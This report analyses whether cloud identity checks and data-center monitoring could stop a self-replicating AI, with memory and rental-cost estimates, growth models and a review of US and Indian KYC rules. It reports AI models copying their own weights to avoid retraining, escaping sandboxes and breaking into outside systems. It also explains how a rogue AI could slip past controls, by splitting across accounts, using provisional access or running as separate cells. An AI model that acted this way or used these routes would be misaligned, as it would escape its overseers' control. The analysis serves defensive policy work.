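# Cloud and data-center access controls as a barrier to self-replicating AI

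## What a self-replicating AI needs, and where access controls could stop it

Access controls are the checks that sellers of computing power use to decide who may use their machines and for how long. A cloud company may verify a customer's identity and payment, and watch for signs of abuse once the machine is running. Companies introduced these checks to deal with human customers such as fraudsters, spammers, and people who don't pay. A newer question is whether the same checks would hold back a self-replicating AI, meaning an AI system that sets up more running copies of itself on other machines without human help. Every copy would need a computer, and most of the computers that run large AI models well belong to companies that rent them out.

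Experts disagree about how much protection that dependence gives. In September 2026, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the spread of today's best models across outside machines "completely unrealistic" because very little infrastructure could host them (Gulf News, *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, 2026). A month later, the AI company Anthropic warned that models might soon replicate without any access to data centers (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Thickstun was talking about the most capable models and Anthropic was talking about small ones.

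### Weights, chips and rented machines

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a modest amount of software to run them. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and a copy works exactly like the original. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. It takes far less computing power than training, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, and an AI that only makes more copies of itself doesn't need to train anything. An agent (a model that acts on a computer instead of only answering questions) also needs a "harness", the program that passes the model its instructions and carries out its commands. When Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested self-copying on a closed network with planted security flaws, the successful models moved both weights and harness to the new machine, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed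 by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. The weights have to fit into the GPUs' memory for the model to run at a usable speed, and the biggest models need several GPUs linked together. Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-center GPUs that would do the same work. GPUs are expensive, so many users rent them from a cloud provider by the hour. The customer opens an account, enters a payment method, picks a machine and controls it remotely a few minutes later. The provider keeps the physical machine and can shut it down at any time, which could let the provider stop a self-replicating AI running on it.

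Some agents hold no weights and instead send requests over the internet to a commercial model and act on the replies. The company that runs the model can stop this by cancelling the access key. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control, that used leaked credentials to send millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours, until someone revoked the credentials. Human criminals were behind the botnet, but an AI that relied on leaked credentials would face the same cutoff. Revoking credentials would not cut off an AI that holds its own weights.

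### Where a rogue AI could come from

A rogue AI is an AI system running without the permission or effective control of any responsible person. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel similarly described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

A self-replicating AI could originate from a leak of weights that a company keeps private. A thief could copy the weights, or the model could copy them itself during a task that gives it access to the right servers. In a 2025 safety test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to steal and back up its own weights after it was led to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it, as Platformer recounted in *A big week for AI denialism*.

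Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal them. A person could start the model with an instruction to keep itself running and then leave it unattended. The developer cannot recall the weights once they have been downloaded.

The remaining origin is an agent that exceeds a legitimate task, and most of the publicly known incidents of summer 2026 seem to be of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) concluded in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that the agents involved seemed to pursue their assigned task rather than any broader goal. Some researchers therefore object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in badly secured test environments.

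Misra has a point about motive. It affects whether an agent persists, since one pursuing a test score has no obvious reason to keep copying itself after the test ends. Motive matters much less to a company renting out computers, which can ask whether an identifiable person is responsible for what a machine does. If an agent rents a server on its own initiative, nobody is, whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

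### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports use "escape" for several different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four. An AI breaks in when it gains unauthorized access to somebody else's system. It breaks out when it leaves the sandbox, the sealed environment in which its developer is testing it. In a full escape, it would run on independent hardware beyond its developer's reach. In insider infiltration, it would work against an organization from within that organization's systems. On 9 October 2026, Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and that full escape and insider infiltration were hypothetical but perhaps close.

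Breaking in and breaking out can occur separately. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organizations without having to break out, because a misconfigured test had left them a live internet connection, as IST explains. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a sandbox but attacked nobody, according to Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet*. OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026, when they left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Even then, the weights stayed on OpenAI's own computers. If all else had failed, somebody could have found those machines and unplugged them, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes, but a full escape would remove that option.

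No full escape was publicly known by late November 2026. Outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration set off speculation about superintelligent AI, which the Homeland Security Secretary added to. But IBTimes UK reported in *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) that the evidence pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. The lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that no escape had happened, because two of the three companies that Claude models broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Hindustan Times.

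It is less clear whether insider infiltration is only hypothetical. Hindustan Times quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying in November that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents in the July incident. By that description, Sourbut's label of "hypothetical" looks too cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* also treats the possibility of unauthorized AI deployments inside AI companies as a present concern.

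An AI that misuses its developer's machines doesn't go through customer checks. The developer has already paid for the hardware, so the AI doesn't need to open an account or pay a bill. Only the developer's own security can stop it there. Cloud access controls start to matter when the AI tries to leave those machines.

### The chain from money to the next copy

To run on outside hardware, an AI has to obtain money or credentials, get an account or a machine, install the model, and keep it running. It has to repeat these steps for each new copy.

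Something like the opening steps has already happened on a small scale. In one of the misconfigured tests, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account at PyPI, a public library of Python software. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried to obtain funds and failed, but according to IST, it got the account anyway by finding a free email provider and completing the registration by other means. It is uncertain how far this carries over to GPUs, since months of time on a data-center GPU are harder to get for free than an email address.

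A self-replicating AI can get a machine in three ways. It can rent one, posing as a customer or acting through a person who is one. It can steal one by taking over a server, a household device or somebody's cloud account. Or it can run on hardware that it has bought or that a human helper has supplied. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, described the first two to Gulf News. He said that once an AI runs on an outside GPU, either it pays for the service itself or the people paying do not know it is there, so no one is in a position to turn it off. It could then hack more hardware or find money, he said, for instance in Bitcoin.

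Aguirre's "no one" is too strong for rented machines, because the provider can still switch off a computer if it distrusts the user. But the provider needs a reason for distrust, and the table shows that some steps in the chain give it more chances to find one than others.

| Step | Renting | Stealing | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or credentials | Payment checks | The victim's own security | Payment checks by a bank or shop |
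| Account or machine | Identity checks, also called know-your-customer (KYC) checks | No new check on a stolen account: its real owner has already passed | Little: a shop seldom asks what a graphics card is for |
| Install the model | Little: honest customers install models too | Network monitoring, if the victim has any | Nothing |
| Keep it running | Billing, data-center monitoring, complaints from outsiders | A victim who notices the bill or the load; the provider's monitoring | The internet provider, or the police |
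| Repeat | The same checks again, and a search for linked accounts | The defenses of the next victim | Another purchase, and someone to plug it in |

Policy proposals often put identity checks first, but these checks appear in only one cell of the table. Hindustan Times reports that during the Hugging Face attack, the agents also compromised a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud platform. The account belonged to a real customer, who would have passed a stricter identity check.

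An AI's files are so large that installing them on a new machine seems likely to be noticed on a well-monitored corporate network. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted by Futurism, argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would make a great deal of "noise". His argument does not apply to a rented GPU server, where legitimate customers often start by downloading a file of that size.

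Most household devices lack even the defenders that a corporate network has. Anthropic's researchers bought fifteen Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a single model across them, very slowly, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). No cloud provider controls access to these boxes. The household's internet provider can cut the connection, but it must first notice the infection.

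### Survival, growth and parity

Whether a barrier works depends on which of three outcomes it is supposed to prevent. The weakest is survival, in which at least one copy of the rogue AI is running or stored somewhere from which it can start again. The second is growth, in which the number of running copies increases. The third is parity, in which the rogue population has enough computing power to rival legitimate users, such as a large AI company.

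Survival is the hardest of these to prevent, because the AI needs only one gap. Suppose, for illustration, that identity checks stop 99 of every 100 attempts to open an account, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% at 300 attempts. Under these assumptions, the checks would do little to prevent survival if the AI could make hundreds of attempts.

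The same check might still prevent growth. If each copy makes one attempt a day, it gains a new machine about once every hundred days. If providers find and shut down a typical copy within thirty days, the number of copies on rented machines shrinks. A few copies could survive on a forgotten server or in a helper's garage, but the AI would not be spreading. Real attempts would not be independent, because providers can learn from the applications they refuse and an AI can learn which providers ask the fewest questions.

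Parity depends on how much computing capacity an AI has. An AI that hijacked household devices month after month would keep growing but could remain far below the capacity of one large data center. Close scrutiny of big GPU orders might therefore prevent parity without slowing that growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, IBTimes UK reports. That growth and damage could happen without parity. Thickstun's point about scarce infrastructure applies most strongly to parity and much less to survival, because developers need whole data centers to serve millions of users at once, while a single copy needs only a small part of one.

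A newly escaped AI would ordinarily start small, so a barrier that prevents it from growing also prevents it from reaching parity. The exception is an AI that has already taken over a large part of its developer's own machines. It would start with computing power that a population of AI copies outside the developer might need months of undisturbed copying to reach, and it would not have had to pass any customer checks to get it.

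## How much computing power it needs, and what makes its numbers grow or shrink

A stolen account with one GPU is enough to run some models but not others. The hardware that one copy needs determines how many machines a rogue AI must obtain, how much it must pay for them, and how conspicuous its order looks to a provider. Whether the AI then spreads depends on how fast copies obtain new machines and how fast somebody shuts them down.

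### The memory one copy occupies

A simple formula gives the memory that one copy needs:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. Developers often release them at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Engineers can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which cuts the file to a half or a quarter of its size but loses some quality. A model with 9 billion parameters takes 18 GB at 16 bits or 4.5 GB at 4 bits, and one with 30 billion takes 60 GB at 16 bits or 15 GB at 4 bits.

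GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is far larger. The developer lists it at 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2*. "Active" means that only those 40 billion take part in producing any one token (a word or a piece of a word). This saves calculation, but it doesn't save memory. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, explains that all 744 billion have to sit in GPU memory, because fetching them on demand would be too slow. They take 1,488 GB at 16 bits and 744 GB at 8 bits. Nvidia's 4-bit version takes about 465 GB, more than the 372 GB that the formula predicts, because Nvidia left some layers at higher precision, as vLLM's *GLM-5.2* explains. (vLLM is a widely used program for running models.)

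The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token it has read, so it doesn't have to recompute them. It needs more as a task gets longer. The cloud company Vultr measured this on GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size, using eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The weights filled 89 GiB of each chip's memory (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). That left 64 GiB per chip for working memory, enough for 691,392 tokens in total.

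An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so either of the two smaller models fits on one. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which is too little for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. vLLM lists eight H200s (141 GB each) as the standard setup for GLM-5.2, and eight B200s (180 GB each) for its full context of a million tokens.

Rental prices for the same chip vary a lot. Narahari, in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide on the website of the GPU marketplace Akash, puts most single H100s at $2 to $7 an hour as of November 2026. One provider charges $3.49 an hour, or about $84 a day, according to Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026*. Amazon's cloud charges $47.76 an hour for a server with eight H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). H200s usually cost somewhat more than H100s, so the last row of the table is probably a little low.

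| Model | Weights at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Rented hardware that is enough | Approximate rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 18 / 9 / 4.5 GB | Part of one H100 | Under $84 |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 / 30 / 15 GB | One H100 | $84 |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 1,488 / 744 / 465 GB | Eight H200s, at 8 bits | $670 to $1,150, at H100 prices |

B200s cost even more than H200s. The investor Tunguz put the difference at $1.80 per chip-hour in July 2026, or about $14 an hour for a server of eight. The smallest model, stored at 4 bits per parameter, fits on an ordinary gaming card, so it doesn't need a data-center chip.

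One copy of the weights can also do the work of many agents, because a server can process many conversations at once. For GLM-5.2 on eight B200s, vLLM's suggested starting limit is 32 simultaneous conversations. A provider that shuts down one such server could therefore stop 32 agents, and a count of machines may understate how much a rogue AI can do.

### Splitting a model across machines

The best private models may be too large for any single server, although their developers don't publish the sizes. An AI that stole such a model would have to spread it over several connected servers.

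The usual way to split a model across machines over a slow connection is to put consecutive blocks of layers on different machines. Each machine processes a token and sends its result to the next. *Idle speculations on pipeline parallelism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this needs little bandwidth because the machines exchange only these intermediate results, never the weights. To keep every machine busy, the operator has to feed in new work before the earlier work has finished.

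In a 2024 LessWrong exchange about AI replication, Hjalmar Wijk estimated how well this would work. Wijk is a researcher at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own. His estimate, which appears in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, assumes a model with about 10 trillion parameters, a quarter of them active for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 10 terabytes. He assumed it would be spread over 20 servers with eight H100s each, which together have 12.8 terabytes of memory.

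Each server sends the next one 32,768 numbers per token, or about 32 kB at one byte per number. A connection of 1 GB per second, which another participant considered normal for a data center's internet link, can carry this data for at most about 30,000 tokens per second. Real connections rarely run at full capacity, so Wijk halved this to 15,000 tokens per second.

He then compared that with what the chips can do. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and each server holds a twentieth of the model:

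2 × 10 trillion ÷ (4 × 20) = 250 billion operations per token

At 15,000 tokens a second, each server performs 3.75 quadrillion operations a second. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gives a peak of 198 quintillion 8-bit operations a second for 100,000 H100s, or nearly 16 quadrillion for the eight in each server. The servers would run at about 24% of their peak, in line with Wijk's figure of 20 to 25%. At peak speed the chips could handle about 63,000 tokens a second, but the connection is the bottleneck because it delivers at most 30,000. Wijk called 1 GB per second "sort of borderline".

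Models have become sparser, which makes the problem worse. GLM-5.2 uses about one parameter in 19 for each token, while Wijk assumed one in four. If his 10-terabyte model were that sparse, 32 kB per token would still have to cross the connection, but the chips would do far less computation per token, and their utilization would fall to about 5%. Wijk had warned that a much sparser model could make the constraint "quite harsh".

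The problem gets worse when the machines are far apart. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the fast cables between server racks at about 400 GB per second and an internet connection at about 100 MB per second. At internet speed, Wijk's setup would manage no more than 3,000 tokens a second, and each token would have to make 19 trips between machines, one after another. Scattered machines are therefore poorly suited to running a very large model, even if they have enough combined memory to hold it.

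None of this rules it out. Even 1,500 tokens a second would keep 30 agents working at 50 tokens a second each, if the delays between machines allowed that speed. Cost is probably the harder problem. At $3.49 an hour each, 160 H100s cost about $560 an hour, or $400,000 a month, and few new customers place orders that large unnoticed. Newer chips reduce the number of servers needed, though. A server with eight B200s has 1.44 terabytes of memory, so seven servers could barely hold the weights of the 10-terabyte model, and four could hold them at 4 bits.

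### When the numbers grow

Let *N* be the number of running copies. The acquisition rate *a* is the number of new running copies that each copy sets up per day, and the removal rate *d* is the fraction of copies that stop running per day, whether a provider closes the account, the money runs out or the owner of a hijacked machine cleans it. The population then changes by

(*a* − *d*)*N* copies per day.

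A copy survives for 1/*d* days on average, so over its lifetime it leaves *a*/*d* successors. The population grows exponentially if this ratio is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Epidemiologists use the same ratio for diseases and call it the reproduction number.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive the same condition from the success rate of single attempts. Suppose a successful attempt adds one copy, and 10% of the existing copies disappear in the time an attempt takes. The population then grows if more than 10% of attempts succeed. A low success rate in a test of self-copying is therefore reassuring only if copies also disappear quickly.

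As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each copy sets up a new one every 10 days and survives for 30 days, leaving three successors. The table shows what happens to 100 copies if controls halve the acquisition rate, cut survival to 10 days, or do both.

| One new copy every | Average survival | Successors per copy | 100 copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 3 | about 5,500 |
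| 20 days | 30 days | 1.5 | about 270 |
| 10 days | 10 days | 1 | 100 |
| 20 days | 10 days | 0.5 | 5 |

The two controls shrink the population only in combination. Identity checks mainly reduce acquisition and monitoring mainly increases removal, so mediocre versions of both can achieve more than a fairly good version of one.

These figures are averages, and luck matters when there are only a few copies. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates the chance that one compromised AI trading agent starts an outbreak of harmful instructions that never dies out. If copies multiply at a constant rate *a* and disappear at a lower constant rate *d*, the chance that the descendants of a single copy all die out is *d*/*a*. With an average of three successors per copy, that chance is one in three for a single starting copy and about 1 in 59,000 for ten. Quick action against the first few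 copies is therefore much more effective than the same action a month later.

A ratio below one doesn't keep the population at zero if people keep starting new copies. In the last row of the table, the population shrinks by 5% a day. If someone released one new copy every day, it would settle at about 20 copies. With open-weight models in circulation, even a world with good controls might have a small, changing population of rogue copies.

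Cooperation between copies could have a larger effect on whether the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka suppose that copies pool their work on a shared attempt to obtain machines, and that each doubling of the pooled work removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. The chance of success then rises with the size of the group. As a made-up example, suppose a lone copy succeeds 10% of the time, each doubling of the group cuts the failure rate by a tenth, a success doubles the population, and 30% of copies disappear between attempts. Five copies would succeed slightly less than 30% of the time and shrink in number, while six would succeed slightly more often than that and grow, even though no single copy had become more capable.

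Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect. An AI that has already taken over part of its developer's machines could start above the threshold, which would make it more dangerous than its capabilities suggest. The threshold would also mean that a test with a handful of agents cannot show that a thousand are safe. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory, not a forecast. They also assume that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. If it is easier, the removal rate rises with the population and counteracts the benefit of cooperation.

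### Paying the rent

An AI that rents its machines has to earn more than they cost. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and the AI can make $1 an hour continuously and without help, something like exponential growth follows.

A copy must cover its running costs to survive, and it must earn more than that to replicate. A copy that pays $84 a day for an H100 and earns $100 saves about $16 a day, or $490 over 30 days. If each new copy costs $600 to set up, counting fees, lost deposits and failed attempts, the average copy disappears before it can afford a successor. The population then shrinks even though every copy earns more than it spends on computing. Access controls can therefore slow an AI down by making each new account more expensive to get, even if they don't refuse it anything.

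There is little evidence on what a model could earn by itself. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a copy of the developer's model page, GLM-5 ended a simulated year of running a vending-machine business with $4,432 in its account, the best result of any open model. At the prices above, that would pay for an eight-H100 server for four to seven days. Such a server could run many businesses at once, but even 32 of them with the same result would bring in only about $390 a day, well short of the $670 a day that the cheapest server in the table costs. A vending machine limits what even a clever operator can earn, so the result is little evidence of what a model could earn from freelance programming or fraud.

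Competition could keep a rogue AI's earnings from honest work low. One reader who replied to Segerie pointed out that companies can legally run the same kind of agent under human supervision, and rent more machines as long as doing so is profitable. This would push the price of the agents' work down toward the cost of the computing, leaving a rogue AI with hardly any profit. The argument seems right for services that anyone can sell with a downloaded model, but it doesn't cover crime, where legal companies don't compete.

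The budget condition is the same whether an AI pays its rent with earned or stolen money. An AI that hijacks machines doesn't have to meet that condition, because the victim pays for the hardware and electricity. Its growth depends on how fast it can break into machines and how long it goes unnoticed. A small model has an advantage whether it rents or hijacks machines, since it needs $84 a day or less, compared with $670 or more for GLM-5.2, but it is likely to be worse at earning money and at breaking into machines.

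### Where the simple model fails

The rates cannot stay constant, because in the example with three successors, a single copy would then have about 37 billion descendants after a year, far more than there are GPUs to run them. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models malicious instructions spreading among connected agents, shows that with a fixed number of targets and regular cleanup, the number of infected agents rises to a stable level. For machines, that level is the number within reach multiplied by (1 − *d*/*a*), where *a* is the acquisition rate at the start, when all of them are still free. With 10,000 machines within reach and three successors per copy, the level would be about 6,700. Halving the acquisition rate would lower it to about 3,300.

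Rentable chips are already in short supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that capacity without a contract had sold out for every type of GPU. A shortage means higher rents and longer waits for everyone, including a rogue AI, though people disagree about how well a rogue AI could compete for the remaining chips. A shortage does much less to stop an AI from hijacking machines, because their owners have already bought or rented them.

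The model also treats each shutdown as independent, but a provider that recognizes one rogue account can look for others with the same payment details or behavior and close them all in an afternoon. A population could therefore double every ten days for months and then lose nearly all its copies at once. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of rogue behavior passing from one agent to another, lists shared causes of failure among the factors that can shift the threshold for spread.

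Wijk responded that a rogue AI might operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements. Suppose a cell has a 90% chance of being caught within a year. If one discovery exposes all the cells, the AI has a 10% chance of lasting the year. If there are 50 cells and nothing links them, the chance that at least one lasts is over 99%. But complete separation is hard to maintain when every cell runs the same model and tends to make the same mistakes.

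*N* excludes copies that aren't running. A stored copy needs no GPU, and a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on a cheap memory stick. The number of running copies can fall to zero while a model file and a small program to restart it remain on a forgotten server. If the model is open-weight, the AI doesn't have to hide the weights, because it can download them again.

Finally, the rates change as providers and the AI learn from each other, or as the AI switches to a newer model. The average removal rate can also fall without any learning or any loosening of providers' checks, because copies at strict providers are removed sooner. For example, an AI might start with equal numbers of copies at strict providers, where they survive for 10 days on average, and at lax providers, where they survive for 100. After 30 days with no new copies, about 94% of the remaining ones would be at the lax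 providers, and the average removal rate would have dropped sharply.

A market-wide average of *a*/*d* can mislead for the same reason. If *a*/*d* were 0.5 at most providers and 3 at a few, the population would still grow at those few until it ran out of machines there.

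## Identity checks on cloud customers

An AI that rents its machines can multiply only as fast as it can open accounts, so identity checks might slow the rate at which it acquires them. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they help keep out money launderers. The two best-known American proposals to extend them to cloud computing targeted foreign hackers and companies training very large models, rather than rogue AI.

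### The steps of a check

Suppose a small design company applies to rent GPUs. The provider first collects identifying details. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest asking for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and directors. The provider then checks the answers, for instance by looking the company up in a government registry.

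A registered company can still be a front for someone else, so the provider also has to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the company or owns a large part of it. US rules usually define this as substantial control or a stake of at least 25%.

Next, the provider scores the risk. It might examine a customer more closely if their money has no clear source, and it would refuse one on a sanctions list. It records what information it collected and how it checked it, so that investigators can find the customer later. It also reports certain customers to the government. It checks again if the design firm changes owners or suddenly uses far more computing power than design work needs.

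These checks should give the provider an identifiable person or organization that is accountable for what the rented machine does. A rogue AI has no such customer to present, so it has to invent one, use a real person's identity, or find a provider that doesn't check identities.

Many cloud providers ask new customers for very little information. When the US Commerce Department consulted the industry in 2021, respondents said that providers did not all collect the same data before opening an account, but normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

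### A threshold for very large customers

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed full know-your-customer (KYC) checks for any customer whose total computing use approached the amount needed to train one of the most powerful models. They wanted the US government to know who was training these models. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

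The provider can measure a customer's computing use without looking at the customer's code or data. It already bills by the chip-hour, and multiplying the hours by the speed of the chip gives the number of operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access. They expect few surprises, because orders of this size usually go through a sales team and most customers would be far below or well above the threshold.

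A footnote in their paper describes a hypothetical self-replicating model that behaves like a computer worm and looks for more computing power to copy itself. According to the footnote, providers should verify that anyone given access is a legitimate legal entity. But the paper does not cover inference, and a threshold set for training is much too high to detect an AI that only runs copies of itself.

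Rough arithmetic shows how much too high the threshold is. At the $3.49 per H100-hour used earlier, $50 million buys about 14 million chip-hours. One copy of a large open-weight model on an eight-chip server uses about 70,000 chip-hours a year, so its account would take about two centuries to reach the threshold. A thousand such servers on a single account would reach it in about 75 days, but if each server had its own account, every account would still take two centuries.

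US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split large sums across days and accounts to avoid the reports. Lawmakers made this practice, known as "structuring", a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try something similar, and proposed that cloud providers share information to find customers who split one project across several companies. They noted that antitrust law might hinder this. One remedy they mention is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

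Comparing customer lists across cloud providers would work less well against a rogue AI than against a developer who splits up a training run. The developer has to recombine the pieces, which is slow and leaves traces, while copies of a self-replicating AI don't need to be recombined. If each copy also signs up under a different name, the names on the lists won't match, and the providers would have to find the link in payment details or internet addresses.

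### The Commerce Department's proposal

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, focuses on much smaller customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it in response to foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators catch up. A rogue AI that changed machines whenever a provider closed its account would behave in much the same way.

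The rule would cover any US company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It would set no minimum size and would include free trials. US resellers would have the same duties as the companies whose services they resell. Foreign subsidiaries of US companies would be exempt, but foreign resellers would have to run equivalent checks. A US provider would have to end its relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings.

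The provider would ask everyone opening an account for a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number, and would log the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. It would have to verify these details only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. It could use any method, with or without documents, that let it form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

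A provider would have to report to the government when it knew that a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. A provider that was aware of a high probability of this and chose not to look would also count as knowing. The Department left the technical definition of such a model to later rules.

The reporting duty would miss a rogue AI that doesn't train anything. The identification duty fits better, since it applies even to a single cheap server, but an AI that invents a customer could avoid the check by making that customer American. The proposal would require providers to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. What that means in practice is unclear, and a provider that wants to keep signup quick has a reason to interpret the phrase loosely.

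A less obvious weakness is that customers could use accounts before being verified. The proposal would let providers set terms for using an account while the check is pending, although the Department asked for comments on whether to allow this. If provisional access lasted a week, a copy of an AI could keep running by opening one new account a week, and could multiply by opening more, without ever passing a check. Restricting pending accounts to machines without GPUs would prevent most of this.

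### What the law required by late 2026

The Commerce proposal does not seem to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The reporting duty for training runs and the checks by foreign resellers have also lost their legal basis, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify foreign customers rests on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still finalize that part.

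Congress has been working on a different problem, Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. US export controls restrict the sale of these chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent them over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would bring such rentals under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill was still moving through Congress when another law firm, Freshfields, published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* on 30 July 2026.

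Supporters of the bill disagree slightly about how large the gap in current controls is. The sponsors of the Senate version say that the Commerce Department has no authority to require a license for remote access (statement from Senator McCormick's office, 2025). IAPS, a think tank, says in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* only that current controls "do not clearly reach" rented chips. It also warns that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

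Either version would let the Department restrict certain users, mostly Chinese and Russian ones. To comply, providers would probably have to learn more about their customers, which would also help against a rogue AI. But they would be checking whether a customer belongs to a prohibited country or company, so they would have no reason to reject a rogue AI posing as a web developer in Ohio.

One KYC requirement did take effect in January 2026, for AI chips rented from data centers in China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Commerce Department considers exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. The exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and must list the remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.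 Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule mentions inference as well as training.

A Chinese data center that buys H200s under this rule has to screen the people who rent them, while an American data center with the same chips has no comparable general duty. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before renting out advanced AI chips, and neither the Commerce proposal nor the House vote changed that.

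India comes closer to identifying every customer. In 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centers, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact details, along with the purpose of the rental, and to keep these records for five years. The directions cover domestic as well as foreign customers, regardless of how much computing power they rent. Other countries leave more to the provider's discretion, and a rogue AI can look among them for a provider with weaker checks.

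### Where to draw the line

A government that wanted to use KYC checks to hold back self-replication would have to decide which accounts to check. The table compares three options. The low threshold is hypothetical and set at a server with eight linked GPUs, because running one copy of a large open-weight model takes roughly that much hardware.

| | High threshold (about $50 million of computing) | Low threshold (eight linked GPUs) | Every account |
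|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue copies covered | Only a huge population on one account | Copies of the largest models | All copies on accounts that the AI opens itself |
| Cost | Low: a handful of customers | Moderate: many startups and universities | High: every hobbyist and student |
| Privacy | Little lost: large companies already disclose most of this | Some customers must reveal owners and purpose | Nobody can rent a server anonymously |
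| Small firms | Hardly affected | GPU rental companies affected | All sellers affected, including resellers |

Egan and Heim defend the high threshold by arguing that checking everyone would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the industry. They are probably right when the goal is to find large training runs. A high threshold may also help prevent parity, but it does almost nothing to prevent survival or growth.

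An AI can easily stay below a low threshold based on total chip-hours by abandoning each account before it reaches the limit. A threshold based on the number of chips linked together at one time is much harder to evade. Eight single GPUs on eight accounts would be a poor substitute for eight linked GPUs because the connections between them are so slow. The AI could avoid the check by switching to a model that fits on one GPU, but that would probably make it less capable. This would still help defenders, though less so as small models improve.

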